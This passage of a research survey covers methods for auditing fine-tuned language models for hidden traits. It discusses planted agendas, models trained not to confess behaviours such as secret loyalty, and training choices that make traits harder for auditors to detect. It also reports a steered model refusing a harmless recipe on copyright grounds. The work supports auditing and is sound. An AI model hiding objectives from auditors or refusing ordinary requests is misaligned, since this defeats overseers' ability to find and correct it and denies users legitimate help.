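This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift was overfitting. The result for Gemma on ordinary text was unclear because replacing activations along other directions also disrupted that model.

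The explanation also implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace. When the researchers added one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts, the trace shrank considerably. When they used equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Some models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well from the mixture. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The 91% success rate therefore applies to models trained on a single theme.

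### Describing activations in words

Reading a list of tokens still leaves a lot to interpretation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations directly. An activation oracle receives a question in ordinary language along with one or more activation vectors from the model under study. Each vector v is added to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after rescaling to the same length:

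h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about the instructions a model has received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words that come before or after the recorded activations. All these activations come from the original model. The researchers then apply the oracle to fine-tuned versions without training it further, so its training data includes no activations from a model with a planted secret.

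In one test, the oracle had to name the secret word of a model trained to play Taboo. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model followed encoded instructions and concealed them. The oracle recovered the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Neither test requires a second model.

For model diffing, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between two models' activations and asked what was happening in "this text". They used six models trained on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat. An agent that relied on the oracle's answers averaged a grade of about 2 out of 5, the same as with the method of Minder and colleagues and slightly better than with chat alone. Only one of the six models had become broadly misaligned, so higher grades may not have been possible for the others.

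Activation oracles are easy to use, but they often give wrong answers without indicating how uncertain those answers are. An auditor who gets ten different answers from an oracle needs another way to find out which is right.

### One dictionary of features for two models

An average difference captures shifts that occur on most inputs but could largely miss a change that affects only a few, so some researchers look for individual features instead. They start from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly.

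A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models. It encodes both models' activations on the same text, averages the two codes and keeps only the strongest entries, which gives a sparse code z. It then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own decoder, as W_base z and W_ft z. Feature i therefore has two directions, one per model, and their lengths indicate which model uses it:

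Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(ft)‖ / (‖dᵢ(ft)‖ + ‖dᵢ(base)‖).

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses it.

Standard crosscoders work poorly after narrow fine-tuning. A small change that appears on few inputs contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the limited number of active features mostly represent what the models share. Linear CKA has the same weakness, which makes it insensitive to directions with little variance. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes to address this. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models need not share. It adds a loss that trains these features to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also includes answers that each model wrote to ordinary prompts and runs both models on all of them, which brings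 out differences that fine-tuning caused.

They tested the method on ten model organisms. For each, they took the three unshared features with the most extreme decoder norms and checked whether steering with them changed the relevant behaviour. The new method found a feature that passed this test in all ten cases, while three older crosscoders each found one in four to six cases. An independent grader that saw only the features' strongest examples and two steered answers did about as well as Minder and colleagues' agents on false facts and harmful advice, though worse on the model with a preference for cats.

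In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled misaligned answers. Steering the original model, which normally behaved well, along the same feature also made it misaligned. The feature therefore existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning seems to have made the model use it more.

It is less clear how often the method raises false alarms. Kassem and colleagues count a model organism as a false positive when a method finds nothing in it, but this is a miss. Their actual test for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all unshared features had values within 0.01 of 0.5. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations on every input. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be more informative, since harmless fine-tuning also causes drift.

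### Models with different architectures

Crosscoders have a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so they can also compare models that share only their input text. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divided the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. An A-only feature cannot help reconstruct B's activations, so training does not push it to become a shared feature. They aligned the two models' tokenizations, then trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations.

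Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Earlier work had led them to expect political features, but when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they also found an unexpected feature that made GPT-OSS refuse requests that might involve copyrighted text. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

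These successes came from a long list of candidates, most of which did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In simulations with known answers, the divided dictionary found more of the features unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false positives. Results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening and then testing behaviour.

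An A-only feature also does not mean that B lacks the concept. Llama presumably has information about the Communist Party's positions, but it has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. The method seems less suited to detecting changes from fine-tuning, because in preliminary experiments it had trouble isolating features when one model was a fine-tuned copy of the other.

### What a panel of ordinary models cannot explain

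A pairwise comparison makes it hard to tell which of two models is unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a model with a whole panel instead. They first learn a dictionary of 65,536 features from four models together, which they call an atlas. To audit a new model, they run it and the panel on the same neutral text, and fit a linear map D that predicts the new model's activations h from the panel's feature code z. What remains is the residual,

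r = h − Dz,

and they train a second, smaller dictionary on it. If all models represent ordinary assistant behaviour in similar ways, the atlas should absorb that behaviour and leave the unusual parts in the residual.

To test this on known objectives, they fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen models to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, advocate Ptolemaic astronomy, or argue for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They recorded answers to control prompts and to prompts that brought out each agenda, then ranked residual features by how much more active they were on the prompts that brought out the agenda. A feature for the planted agenda ranked first in all six sets of runs. For the Mistral models, the best relevant feature ranked 12th in a sparse autoencoder trained on the target alone and 9th in a pairwise crosscoder. Suppressing the top six residual directions reduced how often the models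 expressed their agendas from 100% to zero, but sometimes made their answers generic.

However, the ranking relies on transcripts in which the model already displays its agenda. An auditor who can collect those transcripts already knows what the agenda is about, so the test shows that the method can locate the mechanism behind a known behaviour, but not that it would have revealed an unknown one.

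The residual also contains much more than hidden agendas. The atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% of the variance in Qwen's, or 53% when Qwen was in the panel. In the ordinary Qwen model, Wu and Che found residual features for law-and-order arguments and emergency powers. They note that this finding is relative to four Western-trained models, and that a panel with more closely related members might have absorbed the same features. For the same reason, the method would treat an objective shared by every panel member as normal.

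### The same trait, trained in different ways

Most of these tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned in one or two convenient ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on the fine-tuning method. They trained three harmless traits into two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The traits were false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

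They trained each trait in seven ways. In six of them, they trained the finished model further on example conversations, on documents that conveyed the trait, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the pairs, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. In the seventh, which they call integrated training, they repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original post-training, for which all the data are public, and altered part of the data so that the trait was present from the start of that stage. With repeats and variations, they trained 61 models.

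A stronger trait is probably easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the amount of training until all versions of a trait appeared about equally often. In the OLMo models, the training raised the share of answers to relevant questions that showed the trait from about 3% to between 23% and 31% for the baking facts, from about 3% to between 9% and 15% for Italian food, and from about 21% to between 75% and 81% for submarines. On unrelated prompts, the models in the main analysis showed their trait at most 1% of the time, and an investigator who saw only those answers could rarely guess it. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents because their answers to unrelated prompts revealed too much about the trait.

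This design comes close to the situation an auditor would face, because the models' answers to the test prompts look normal.

The researchers tried activation oracles and steering with average activation differences. They also read activation differences as tokens, using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate layer's activations, and a version of it that corrects for changes between layers. The results varied widely. In the last layer of the OLMo submarine models, the probability that the logit lens gave to relevant words ranged from 0.03 after integrated training to 0.69 after training on example conversations alone. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the trait, the model (OLMo or Gemma) and the tool. Sparse autoencoders were so noisy on unrelated prompts that only one of 12 models scored above the noise.

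The order of the training data mattered much less. Three versions of each baking model, trained on the same data in different orders, gave similar results. But the baking facts were hard to detect in most versions, so results for this trait had little room to vary.

### Why some training hides the trait

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models by distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce a teacher model's answers. Each student's architecture differed from its teacher's, and the researchers again matched how often the trait appeared. The table shows how often an investigator identified the trait from an activation oracle's descriptions.

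| Models | Average success |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with integrated training | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers with DPO after post-training | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The lowest rates may be little better than chance. When the researchers applied the judge for one trait to models with a different trait, the success rate was as high as 6.4% in one of the two layers they used and zero in the other.

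Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a trace because its data have an unnatural style. A student trains on answers that a teacher wrote in its usual style, so it learns the trait without the unnatural style. This would also fit the results for DPO if DPO changes a teacher's style less than training on conversations or documents does. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces they found to a theme shared by all the training data, which is useful for the model to encode on every input. Integrated training mixes the examples of the trait into a varied dataset, so the data have no such theme.

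Variety cannot be the whole explanation, though. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that unrelated data reliably weakened the trace, but they did not hold the strength of the trait constant. The trait also became weaker in some of their models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

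Distillation does not always hide a trait either. Some teachers had no special training and showed the trait only because of an instruction in their prompt. Their students' traits were among the easiest to detect, but some of these students also showed the trait more often on unrelated prompts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

These findings make it hard to generalize from earlier success rates. Minder and colleagues report a 91% success rate, but most of their models had been trained on synthetic documents about a single topic. The same method could do much worse on a model that was trained differently but has an equally strong trait. The lower rates in the table are not estimates for real systems either, because the models were tiny and the traits harmless. Szablewski and colleagues expect that traits arising earlier in training might be even harder to detect, but they altered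 only one stage of post-training.

### Damaged model organisms

Unrealistic training can also make a trait harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and 80 from another collection, Pando. Pando models apply a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some had learned to answer with a single word and could no longer explain their decisions, which made them poor stand-ins for a normal assistant.

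Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 Pando models with DPO, which restored much of their general ability. The models that recovered the most ability were also those where the logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule. Among the 19 other models, the logit lens also revealed the trait more easily in those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (rank correlation of 0.76). Because there were so few models and they had three different traits, other differences between the models could explain part of this correlation.

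Narrow fine-tuning may therefore leave an artificial trace that makes the training subject easy to read, but it can also damage the model in ways that make its activations harder to interpret. A test on a single model organism does not show which effect is larger. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models with several training histories and reporting how strongly each model shows its trait. Wang and colleagues would also check that the models still write and reason normally.

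### Auditing without a trusted original

Calculating average differences requires the original model, and activation oracles worked better with it in most of the comparisons where they found anything. In the submarine model where the logit lens gave relevant words a probability of 0.69 using the original, it gave them about 0.00001 when Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuned model alone. The reference may not need to be the fine-tuned model's exact ancestor. When the researchers instead used a sibling that had gone through the same post-training without the trait, activation oracles and steering often gave similar results, but the logit lens results differed widely.

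The largest test without a reference is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers trained each model on either example conversations or documents to give it the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

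| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of an answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all used the models' outputs. Tools that used activations, including activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. For that group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without helping the investigator,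 which might underuse the tool, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

None of the activation tools in AuditBench compared a model with the original Llama, so the result is weak evidence about how well model diffing works. It shows what an auditor can expect when no reference model is available. Because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

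A panel of models or a model from another developer could replace a missing original, but would introduce many more irrelevant differences. Even when the original is available, it must be trustworthy, because model diffing, like Nghiem and colleagues' detector, cannot reveal a problem that the original already had. If a model acquired an objective in pretraining and fine-tuning left that objective unchanged, both versions would have it, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence.
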